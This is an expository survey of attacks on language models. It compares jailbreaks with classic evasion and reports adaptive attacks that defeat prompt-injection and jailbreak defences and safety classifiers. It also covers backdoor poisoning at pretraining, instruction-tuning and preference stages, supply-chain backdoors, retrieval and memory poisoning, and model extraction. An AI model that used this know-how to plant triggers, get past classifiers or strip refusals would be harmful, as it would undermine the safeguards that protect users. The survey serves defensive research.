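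It is fair to say that the mechanism of evasion attacks survived in jailbreaks that use optimised suffixes. The objective has the same form, some of the search methods come from the earlier work, and the attacks transfer between models. But optimised suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak, and by most accounts not the most effective.

### The missing label and the missing limit

The evasion formula contains a correct label, *y*, and a limit on changes to the input, *S*. The suffix objective has no correct label, and nothing limits what a jailbreaker may type. The search fixes the suffix's length only for convenience.

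Rando and colleagues regard the loss of the label as a serious problem for research. A program can count misclassified images, but deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgment. As substitutes for the label, early studies looked for particular phrases in the output, and later ones used a second language model as a judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless, and a judge that is itself a model may be open to attack. People without expert knowledge also struggle, for example when deciding whether dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear which inputs should count, since a user can get harmful output without discovering anything, simply by asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed.

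Image research limits pixel changes so that the original label stays true. With jailbreaks, the provider wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input, so there is no original label to preserve and no need for such a limit. Counting the missing label and the missing limit as independent differences therefore overstates the gap between evasion and jailbreaks.

Researchers also had good reason to doubt the limit to small changes before language models became popular. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed papers on defending classifiers against such changes. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. The papers seldom mentioned real-world examples, and perhaps the most common was a stop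 sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal could knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. They also showed that the usual measure of a change's size is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it is a large change by this measure for most images.

They proposed sorting attackers by what they must preserve:

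- an input indistinguishable from a given original
- the content of a given original, with any visible changes
- an input that would look genuine to a person
- some required content, in an input built from scratch
- nothing at all

Spam and malware belong to the fourth group. A spam message can take any form as long as it delivers the advertisement, and malware can take any form as long as it still runs. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable picture past a social network's filter and does not care how distorted it looks.

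Most jailbreaks also fit this fourth group, because the user can phrase the prompt in any way that still gets the model to produce the information they want. Spam and malware evasion never required changes to be small, so the lack of that requirement in jailbreaking is weak evidence that jailbreaking differs from evasion. The objection holds only under the narrow definition of evasion that image researchers adopted.

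The correct label is harder to drop from the definition of evasion. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the small-change rule but still equated the attacker's success with a labelling error. Jailbreaks could fit this definition if the model's decision to answer or refuse is treated as a classification, with "refuse" as the correct label for a restricted request. An example in the predictive half of the NIST taxonomy supports this reading. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate evasion of text classifiers with an attack that disguises a forbidden word so that a chatbot can still read it but no longer refuses. They observe that the plain and disguised prompts mean the same thing and that the chatbot should have treated them alike. The example therefore has both a correct label and a limit on the change, but the limit applies to meaning instead of pixels.

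Treating a jailbreak as a classification error captures only part of what the jailbreaker wants, though. If a model stops refusing but gives a vague or wrong answer, the refusal decision was an error, yet the user has gained nothing. A spammer, by contrast, succeeds once the filter mislabels the message. The correct label also depends on the provider's policy, so the same answer can be a jailbreak on one service and ordinary output on another, while a photograph of a cat has the same label wherever the classifier runs. This second difference is one of degree, since whether a message is spam can also depend on the recipient.

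### Attacks written by hand, and who they harm

People who experiment with ordinary sentences still routinely find attacks on language models that algorithms miss. Nasr and colleagues explain that researchers found algorithms that needed little computation and broke image classifiers' defences far more reliably than any person could, and then expected the same of language models.

Following earlier research, Vassilev and colleagues give two explanations for why handwritten jailbreaks work. The first is mismatched generalisation: a model can understand far more kinds of input than its safety training covered. If a request arrives in an unusual form, the model can still use its pretrained abilities to process it but may not refuse. This resembles evasion, where a classifier also fails on inputs unlike those it learned from. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to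 follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and an attacker finds wording that makes these objectives conflict. An ordinary classifier has only one objective, so this flaw has no close equivalent in the older attacks.

Being written by hand is not enough to distinguish jailbreaks from evasion, because real attackers on predictive systems seldom use optimisation either. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 evasion attempts, which used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that American state agencies used, some of them by people wearing masks. Optimisation was typical of laboratory evasion, but the spammers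 who moved their text into pictures in 2005 did not use it.

The identity of the victim is a better argument for a separate category, but it also needs care, because both jailbreaks and evasion can harm third parties. A jailbreak might help a user defraud a stranger. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar example for evasion, in which someone posts intimate pictures of another person past an automatic filter, and the victim is neither the attacker nor the filter's operator. In another of their examples, a pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright detector to viewers who willingly accept the distorted picture, at the expense of the rights holder.

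The larger difference is that a jailbreaker wants the model to produce the harmful material, whereas a spammer has already written the advertisement and a pirate already has the match footage. A spam or piracy classifier can only keep existing material from reaching an audience. A model provider can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or remove it afterwards. Rando and colleagues report that removal is hard to verify, because a model that doesn't output some information may still retain it in its weights.

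Access, timing and part of the mechanism carry over from evasion to jailbreaks. The goal does not, because the attacker now wants the model's own output. The mechanism is most similar in optimised suffixes and disguised requests, and least similar in attacks that exploit competing objectives.

### Safety classifiers

Many providers supplement a language model's own refusals with a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs, outputs or both and blocks text it labels unsafe. Getting unsafe text past this classifier is evasion in the old sense, because the attacker makes a predictive system output the wrong label. Evasion would therefore still apply to these products even if every jailbreak of the model itself belonged to a new category.

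In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) put jailbreaks and evasion in one family of attacks. They note that evasion also targets safety classifiers, for example when an attacker changes the form of a text to get past a filter while keeping its meaning.

The attacker has to write text that the classifier labels as harmless but that still has the desired effect on the language model behind it. Malware authors face the same two requirements, since a file that evades the scanner must also run. One message can therefore be both evasion of the classifier and a jailbreak of the model, and an analyst who records only one of them will miss the remedy for the other.

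Nasr and colleagues tested four such detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The tests covered prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the detectors do the same job in both cases. An automated search with access to each detector's verdict and confidence score succeeded in more than 90% of cases against three of them and in 71% against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues connect this to the earlier finding that an attacker can fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time.

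The old definition of evasion does not fit all of their results. Out of context, many of the successful texts read like routine office notices, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also have blocked many innocent messages. If a careful reader shown only the text could not tell whether it was unsafe, it has no correct label in the sense that evasion requires. In such cases the detector lacked information about the situation, which better training on labelled examples would not supply. If the reader would agree that the text is unsafe, the failure is evasion in the strict sense.

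### Published defences against adaptive attackers

If jailbreaks are closely related to evasion, defences against them should fail in similar ways. Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, provide evidence on this from 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team suspected that those papers had tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or against automated attacks that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

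The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to beat it, adapted to the defence's design. They used four kinds of method: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning in which one language model proposes attacks on another, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate texts, and human attackers, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. Attackers had a large computing budget because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take.

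| Kind of defence | Defences | Results against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% for the first two, 96–98% for RPO |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
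| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every attempt bypassed Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests was often very large. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with a standard set and 96% of the time after adaptation. In the scenarios where the team compared people with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people pooled their attempts, but it confirms that a defence can withstand an automated test and still fail against human attackers.

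Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, so the study is more informative about prompt injection than its headline numbers suggest. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed between defences.

They describe jailbreaks and prompt injections as "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. Yet they conclude that testing defences for language models has more in common with computer security, where experts write an attack for each target, than with research on image classifiers. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the weakness and the second is about how to look for it. Even so, they weaken any claim that these attacks are simply evasion, because the search method was a large part of what made evasion research distinctive.

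Defences for image classifiers failed in a similar way. Gilmer and colleagues recount that by 2018, three papers had shown a combined 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Some of those defences hid the gradient, which made the standard attack fail but left the model as easy to fool as before, and attackers got around them by using an approximate gradient. The defences of 2025 often failed because their inventors had tuned them to known attacks and then tested them on similar ones. In both cases, the inventors mistook a test their defence was bound to pass for evidence of safety.

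Jailbreak defence differs from image research in that defenders have no agreed limit *S* to work within. According to Vassilev and colleagues, three kinds of defence proved resilient for images: adversarial training, a method that averages a classifier's answers over random noise, and formal verification. All have drawbacks, such as lower accuracy or heavy computation, but they can work because researchers had agreed on *S*, and a defender can train or prove something within it. The last two can certify that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training, which has given real robustness only when developers generate the attacks inside the training process, and only for the kinds of attack they generate.

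Rando and colleagues base their pessimism on this difference. They argue that adversarial problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older ones. Six of the seven difficulties they list apply to jailbreaks, and the seventh, deciding what counts as one item of training data, has little to do with them. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2026 under the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the adaptive-attack study, so the two are not independent judgments.

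They argue that jailbreaks are not necessarily easier to stop than evasion, even though a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier must keep telling cats from guacamole. A user can split a harmful request into innocent questions, so "never" is difficult to define and to check. They partly agree that the field is at last working on real threats instead of artificial ones, but they would still like some researchers to study restricted versions of the problem, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, because researchers can measure progress only on a well-defined problem. Gilmer and colleagues had complained that such restrictions bear little relation to real attackers. The two papers are less opposed than they look, since both ask researchers to say whether their work is meant to improve security or to advance understanding.

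The strongest objection is that companies can reduce the danger with layers of imperfect safeguards. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attackers, although their own attacks still got through several detectors combined. Rando and colleagues grant that layered systems have protected users and that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones. They believe that companies have made progress on the average case but hardly any on the worst case.

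The adaptive-attack study does not show how far that holds for the models of late 2026. It included models that are now old, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and mostly examined one defence at a time. Its results are strong evidence against trusting a low success rate from a fixed list of attacks, but much weaker evidence about how long a skilled person would now need to break a leading commercial system. Providers use layered safeguards to increase that time, which the study did not measure because it was designed to ignore the resources an attacker needs.

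## Poisoning of training data, instructions and preferences

The name "poisoning" has survived more clearly than "evasion", since four of the five identifiers that the NIST index uses for both predictive and generative AI are forms of poisoning. It is less clear whether the name still means the same thing. A classifier usually learns from one collection of labelled examples, whereas a language model learns in stages from web pages, sample answers and human preferences. An attacker who can reach one of these sources may not be able to reach the others. Some frameworks now also use the word for attacks that involve no training.

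### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model worse across ordinary inputs. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, made the filter reject legitimate mail of every kind. In the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker contributes training examples with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data. It is also hard to hide because it lowers accuracy on the tests that developers already run.

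Targeted poisoning, which affects only a few chosen inputs, is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, so researchers mostly studied clean-label versions.

Backdoor poisoning works on any input that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Gu and colleagues described the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels, and the classifier learned to give the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A backdoored model can score well on ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

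Vassilev and colleagues carry these forms over to generative AI with little change and keep their identifiers, but they classify backdoors differently. The predictive half of the index lists backdoors only as integrity violations, while the generative half also lists them under privacy. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* calls poisoning an integrity attack, although the first common risk it lists is degraded performance, which NIST would put under availability.

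The line between targeted and backdoor poisoning has also blurred. Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning is a language model that produces useless output whenever a query contains a particular word or phrase. By the older definition, that phrase is a trigger and the attack is a backdoor. The older distinction did capture a difference in who sets off the attack, though. An attacker has to get a secret trigger string into the model's input, whereas members of the public will unknowingly set off an attack triggered by a politician's name.

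### Poisoning of web text for pretraining

Pretraining is the stage most exposed to poisoning, because developers scrape text from sites that anyone can edit or buy. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. A publisher can guard against this by also releasing a cryptographic hash of each page, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the page changes. Hashes don't protect against pages that were already malicious when the publisher recorded them.

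Until recently, researchers described poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker must control. A much-cited 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data. Larger models train on more text, so if the required percentage is fixed, the attacker must plant more documents for each new generation of models, and the danger should shrink as models grow.

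Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount.

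The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is per token. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no harder to poison.

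The average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Under the older assumption, an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the same dataset would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The table gives the same calculation for each model size.

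| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at a fixed 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to plant text but need about the same number of documents. That number probably stays steady in part because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. Dilution also seems weak in itself, since in the runs with half and double the data, a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on models of the same size.

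A second experiment tested whether the result depended on the gibberish. The team resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly published 6.9-billion-parameter model, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When training batches were packed with poisoned examples, however, the attack needed more of them in total. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned data. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered thinly, so this exception matters little in practice.

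### Limits of the fixed-count finding

The most important gap in the evidence is what happens after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through instruction tuning and preference training, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. Zhang and colleagues had found that gibberish backdoors survived both stages in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. The team could not explain the pattern from three cases.

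The team also chose simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching to German, because they are easy to measure in a raw pretrained model. A backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action only in certain circumstances might need many more documents, or a number that grows with scale.

The NIST taxonomy's example of a 520-billion-parameter model, trained on 11 trillion tokens, has 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. If 250 documents were still enough at that size, they would make up about 0.000004% of the training data, whereas a 0.1% share would take 6.5 million documents. The steady result from 600 million to 13 billion parameters is good evidence that the number of documents needed grows much more slowly than the dataset, but it can't show that 250 would still be enough for a leading commercial model.

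The experiment also did not test whether an attacker could get 250 documents into a commercial training set, because the team inserted the documents itself. Developers remove duplicates and filter for quality, which seems likely to remove a page of gibberish. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in the older assumption. If the estimate is right, somebody willing to edit Wikipedia on a huge scale could poison a model even under that assumption. If poisoning takes only a few hundred documents, far less determined people could do it.

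The finding also weakens defences that worked on predictive AI. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters find poisoned data more easily when the attacker controls a large share of the training data. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, that share shrinks as the dataset grows. Another defence divides the training data into separate portions, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote of their outputs, so each poisoned document can corrupt only one model. But 250 documents could corrupt 250 models, so a developer would need at least 501 models to guarantee an uncorrupted majority. Training that many might be feasible for small classifiers, but hardly for language models.

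Souly and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model.

### Instruction tuning

People often contribute instruction data deliberately, through open collections or by typing into a company's product. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how a dishonest contributor could use such data to corrupt a model. They tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on examples from many tasks, with some of the examples poisoned. In one experiment, they tried to make a model judge any text mentioning James Bond, an arbitrarily chosen trigger phrase, as positive.

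With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond, averaged over thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on other texts did not fall. Poisoning a sentiment classifier affects only its sentiment judgments, but here poison in a few tasks also affected tasks the attacker had never touched. In a second experiment, designed to degrade performance on every kind of task, the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. Placing 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks had almost no effect, but spreading the same number over 36 tasks cut average scores on unseen tasks by more than 40 points.

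Wan and colleagues also tested a clean-label version, which used only correctly labelled examples. It reached 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. The clean-label distinction has no identifier in the generative half of the NIST index, but it still applies at this stage because instruction data includes answers that a reviewer can check. It no longer applies when there is no correct answer to compare with, which is why *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) separates its attacks on chatbots that answer open-ended questions from classical poisoning.

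The 100 poison examples in the James Bond experiment made up about 2% of the training data, which consisted of ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results don't show whether the number of poison examples or their share of the data mattered. Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment but harder to poison in the second.

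More recently, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally, even when the team used a similar phrase.

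Defences at this stage have reduced accuracy. A partly trained model tends to predict poisoned examples poorly, so Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of the data that their model predicted worst, which eliminated half of the poison. After retraining, the error rate on James Bond texts fell to 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. If the model had trained for six passes over the data instead of two, removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. In practice, developers would not know that the data contained any poison. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a defence called "defensive poisoning", but still identifies human-annotated and open-source data as the weak points.

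### Preference training

In preference training, the most natural attacker is one of the people paid to compare answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and always marks the more harmful answer as better. The goal is a backdoor that switches off the model's refusals when the word is added to any request. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by altering part of a public preference dataset from Anthropic and using it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

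Poisoning just 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model, the first half of the attack. When the secret word was present, the smaller reward model's accuracy in picking the safer answer dropped from 73.3% to 42.5%, which is worse than chance. Its accuracy without the word did not change.

Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the language model took about ten times as much poison, around 5% of the data. The attacker has much less control here than in instruction tuning, where a poisoned example contains the answer the attacker wants the model to learn. A dishonest annotator can only choose between two answers that a model has already written, and during the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward model scores the answers instead of the annotator. The reward model can reinforce harmful answers only if the language model produces them in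 response to the trigger, which may seldom happen when few prompts are poisoned. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the training method tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

When the attack succeeded, reinforcement learning produced a backdoor that worked on new topics, whereas supervised tuning alone did not, even with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. An attacker who wanted harmful answers on only one subject, such as murder, needed to poison about 3% of the data.

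Rando and Tramèr thought that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the count, which seems to conflict with what Souly and colleagues found two years later. In their experiment, a model that went through reinforcement learning twice with 3% poisoned data had a weaker backdoor than one that went through it once with 5%, although the first was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. But the comparison does not isolate the share, because the reward model trained on 3% was also less corrupted. Its accuracy on triggered conversations was 38.2%, against 28.2% at 5%, so it gave the wrong reward less often. The experiment also did not vary the size of the dataset. Since 5% was about 2,100 conversations, a company with ten times as much preference data might need 21,000 poisoned conversations or might still need about 2,100.

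The 2025 study doesn't resolve this, because its fine-tuning tests covered only supervised tuning. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues that found poisoning feasible in several kinds of preference training, including one without a separate reward model. But Souly's group notes that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining had not tested how attack success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

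The 5% figure also depends on conditions that favor the attacker. Each annotator wrote the request and ranked the answers, nobody checked the labels, and the developer used the same requests in both phases of training. Rando and Tramèr took these conditions from a published account of how Anthropic had collected its data. Their observation about filtering seems likely to remain true for longer than the figure. Preference data is supposed to contain harmful requests because it teaches the model to refuse them, so a developer can't find the poison by looking for harmful text.

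### Backdoored models from suppliers

An attacker can skip all of these stages by publishing a model that already contains the backdoor, which is a form of supply-chain model poisoning. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues describe this poisoning as coming from suppliers whose models or components contain malicious code, and for generative AI, from pretrained models that enable a backdoor or targeted attack.

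Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and a scanner can look for it. But a backdoor in the parameters is a set of numbers among billions of others, and Vassilev and colleagues say that finding one requires new methods, such as searching a model's inner workings for features that correspond to a trigger. They also suggest treating any model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its output could do.

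Buyers can't count on their own training to remove a backdoor from a model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned a model, and other research in which they persisted through additional safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, although Hubinger's team did not insert it during pretraining.

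Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a guide to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, says that the poisoning entry covers downloaded models that contain backdoors or embedded malware. OWASP also has a separate supply chain entry, so a backdoored download could reasonably go under either.

### Three cases at the boundary

In every attack so far, the attacker's influence ends up in the model's parameters. The NIST taxonomy's glossary includes this in its definition of poisoning, which it describes as interference with a model during its training stage. An operator can therefore test where the influence lies by deleting the planted text. If the harmful behaviour stops, the influence was in the text, and if it continues, it was in the parameters. The frameworks don't always classify cases by this distinction.

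| Case | Where the influence sits | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in a retrieval database | A stored document | Indirect prompt injection | Data and model poisoning |
| Text planted in an agent's lasting memory | A saved note | No entry of its own | Data and model poisoning, on a broad reading |
| Removal of safety training through fine-tuning | The parameters | Fine-tuning circumvention, with no identifier | No clear entry |

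**Retrieval databases.** An outsider might add a page with a false refund policy to the help pages that a shop's AI assistant searches for answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but place it under indirect prompt injection. They cite work in which a single document served several attacker goals. OWASP's 2025 definition of poisoning includes tampering with "embedding" data, meaning text that software converts into numerical vectors. Promptfoo takes this to include retrieval from external sources.

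The term "embedding" covers two different attacks. An attacker can tamper with the examples used to train the embedding model, which is poisoning in the older sense. An attacker can also add a page that the model then embeds correctly. This second attack doesn't affect training, and deleting the page ends it.

NIST's choice is the better of the two for pages that contain instructions, such as one telling the assistant to send customers to another website. It fits the false refund policy less well, because that page doesn't override any instruction. The assistant repeats what the help pages say, as its developer intended. The attacker gets a wrong answer to a chosen question, which is the goal of targeted poisoning, but does it through a flaw that any reference work has if strangers can edit it. On a strict definition this is neither poisoning nor prompt injection. The sensible remedy is to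 control who can write to the database. An engineer who classifies the problem as prompt injection and installs a detector for hidden commands would miss that remedy.

**Agent memory.** Some agents save notes, such as a user's preferences or lessons from earlier tasks, and read them in later sessions. If an agent reads a malicious web page and saves a note saying that invoices should go to a new address, the note can affect its work weeks later. This resembles a backdoor, since the agent behaves normally until an invoice comes up. But the model's parameters are unchanged, and erasing the note ends the attack. It is better described as delayed prompt injection, at least when the note works as an instruction. A note containing only a false fact raises the same difficulty as the refund policy.

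Vassilev and colleagues mention memory as a feature that agents may have but list no separate attack on it, saying that agents are open to many of the attacks on other generative systems, including both kinds of prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 poisoning entry extends to any point where a system reuses data, which is broad enough to include memory, and OWASP's agentic list also covers it. OWASP's classification has some merit because persistence changes how an operator should respond. Ending the conversation stops an ordinary injection, but with poisoned memory someone has to find the stored note and work out which past actions it influenced.

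If a developer later trains on the notes, the attack becomes poisoning in the full sense, because the planted text shapes the model's parameters and deleting it no longer helps. Rando and Tramèr raise a similar possibility for feedback that developers might collect automatically from chat products with millions of users.

A customer of a fine-tuning service, or anyone with the weights, can change a model's parameters to train away its refusals. NIST's glossary defines model poisoning as a poisoning attack carried out through control of the model, which, taken literally, covers this case. But Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning circumvention beside model poisoning, as a separate use of the same capability, and give it no identifier in the index.

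It is reasonable to separate poisoning from the deliberate removal of safety training, because the victims differ. A poisoner corrupts a model that someone else will trust, so the change must stay hidden. Someone removing safety training wants the altered model for their own use and deceives nobody, except perhaps the provider whose service they are using. The result is closer to a permanent jailbreak. OWASP's wording would cover manipulated fine-tuning data that makes a model less safe, but its list is about risks to an application, and an owner who removes the refusals on purpose has not suffered an attack.

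Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals becomes poisoning when the altered model reaches people who don't know about the change. A customer who publishes such a model as a safe general assistant has carried out a supply-chain attack. A 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. Those accidental cases fall outside the NIST taxonomy because there is no attacker, but a company that deploys the model still has to deal with its weakened refusals.

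## Model extraction and distillation

Besides exposing models to poisoning, instruction tuning gives competitors a way to copy them. A developer can acquire some of the abilities of another company's model by training on its answers, without seeing its parameters. This is distillation, and AI companies call it an attack when the provider has forbidden it. Before 2020, researchers who wrote about copying models usually meant a more exact kind of copying.

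### Recovering a model from its answers

Researchers studying model extraction aimed either to recover the target's parameters or to build a copy that gives the same answers, even if its parameters differ. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined success as close to 100% agreement with the target on the inputs that interest the attacker. Some of the paper's attacks also recovered the exact parameters.

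"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" describes attacks on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. The targets were models the researchers had trained in their own accounts. BigML let customers charge each other for predictions, so a copied model had obvious value. The copy could also reveal something about the training data.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, income *x*<sub>1</sub> and debt *x*<sub>2</sub>, and returns the probability *p* that an applicant will repay:

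$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \beta)}}$$

The attacker doesn't know the two weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, or the bias, *β*. Rearranging the formula turns every returned probability into a linear equation in these three unknowns:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \beta$$

Three equations settle three unknowns, provided the three chosen points do not lie on one straight line. The numbers below are invented.

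| Query (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *β* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *β* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *β* = −0.5 |

So *β* is 0.5, *w*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> is −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can work out, without paying for another query, that the service would return 0.8176 for the point (1, 1).

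Copying a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data the owner trained it on. On the team's data sets that meant 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service.

Neural networks are harder to extract because their equations are not linear. The attacker has to search for parameters that fit the target's answers, much as in training a model. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. The search can end at different parameters from the target's, so a copy can behave like the target without being identical to it.

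The obvious remedy was for services to return only a label, without the probability. The team's attacks on these services still reached more than 99% agreement for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### From solving equations to training on answers

None of the methods for recovering parameters works on a whole commercial language model, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Many of the methods measure how the output moves when an input changes very slightly, but tokens can't be changed slightly. The methods were also designed for plain networks without attention, the component that lets a language model relate one word to another. Providers return numbers of limited precision, if they return any. Tramèr and colleagues needed five queries per parameter for their small network. At that rate, a model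 with 13 billion parameters would take 65 billion queries, even if somebody could solve the resulting equations.

Training on the model's answers avoids all of this. The developer sends prompts to the stronger model (the "teacher"), keeps the good answers, and continues training their own model (the "student") to predict those answers token by token. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. After that, the provider does no more work, and the team can reuse the examples as often as it likes.

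In distillation, the student model need not resemble the teacher in size or design. Tramèr and colleagues studied only copies of the same type as the target model. They left copying into other types of model, which is roughly what distillation does, as an open problem.

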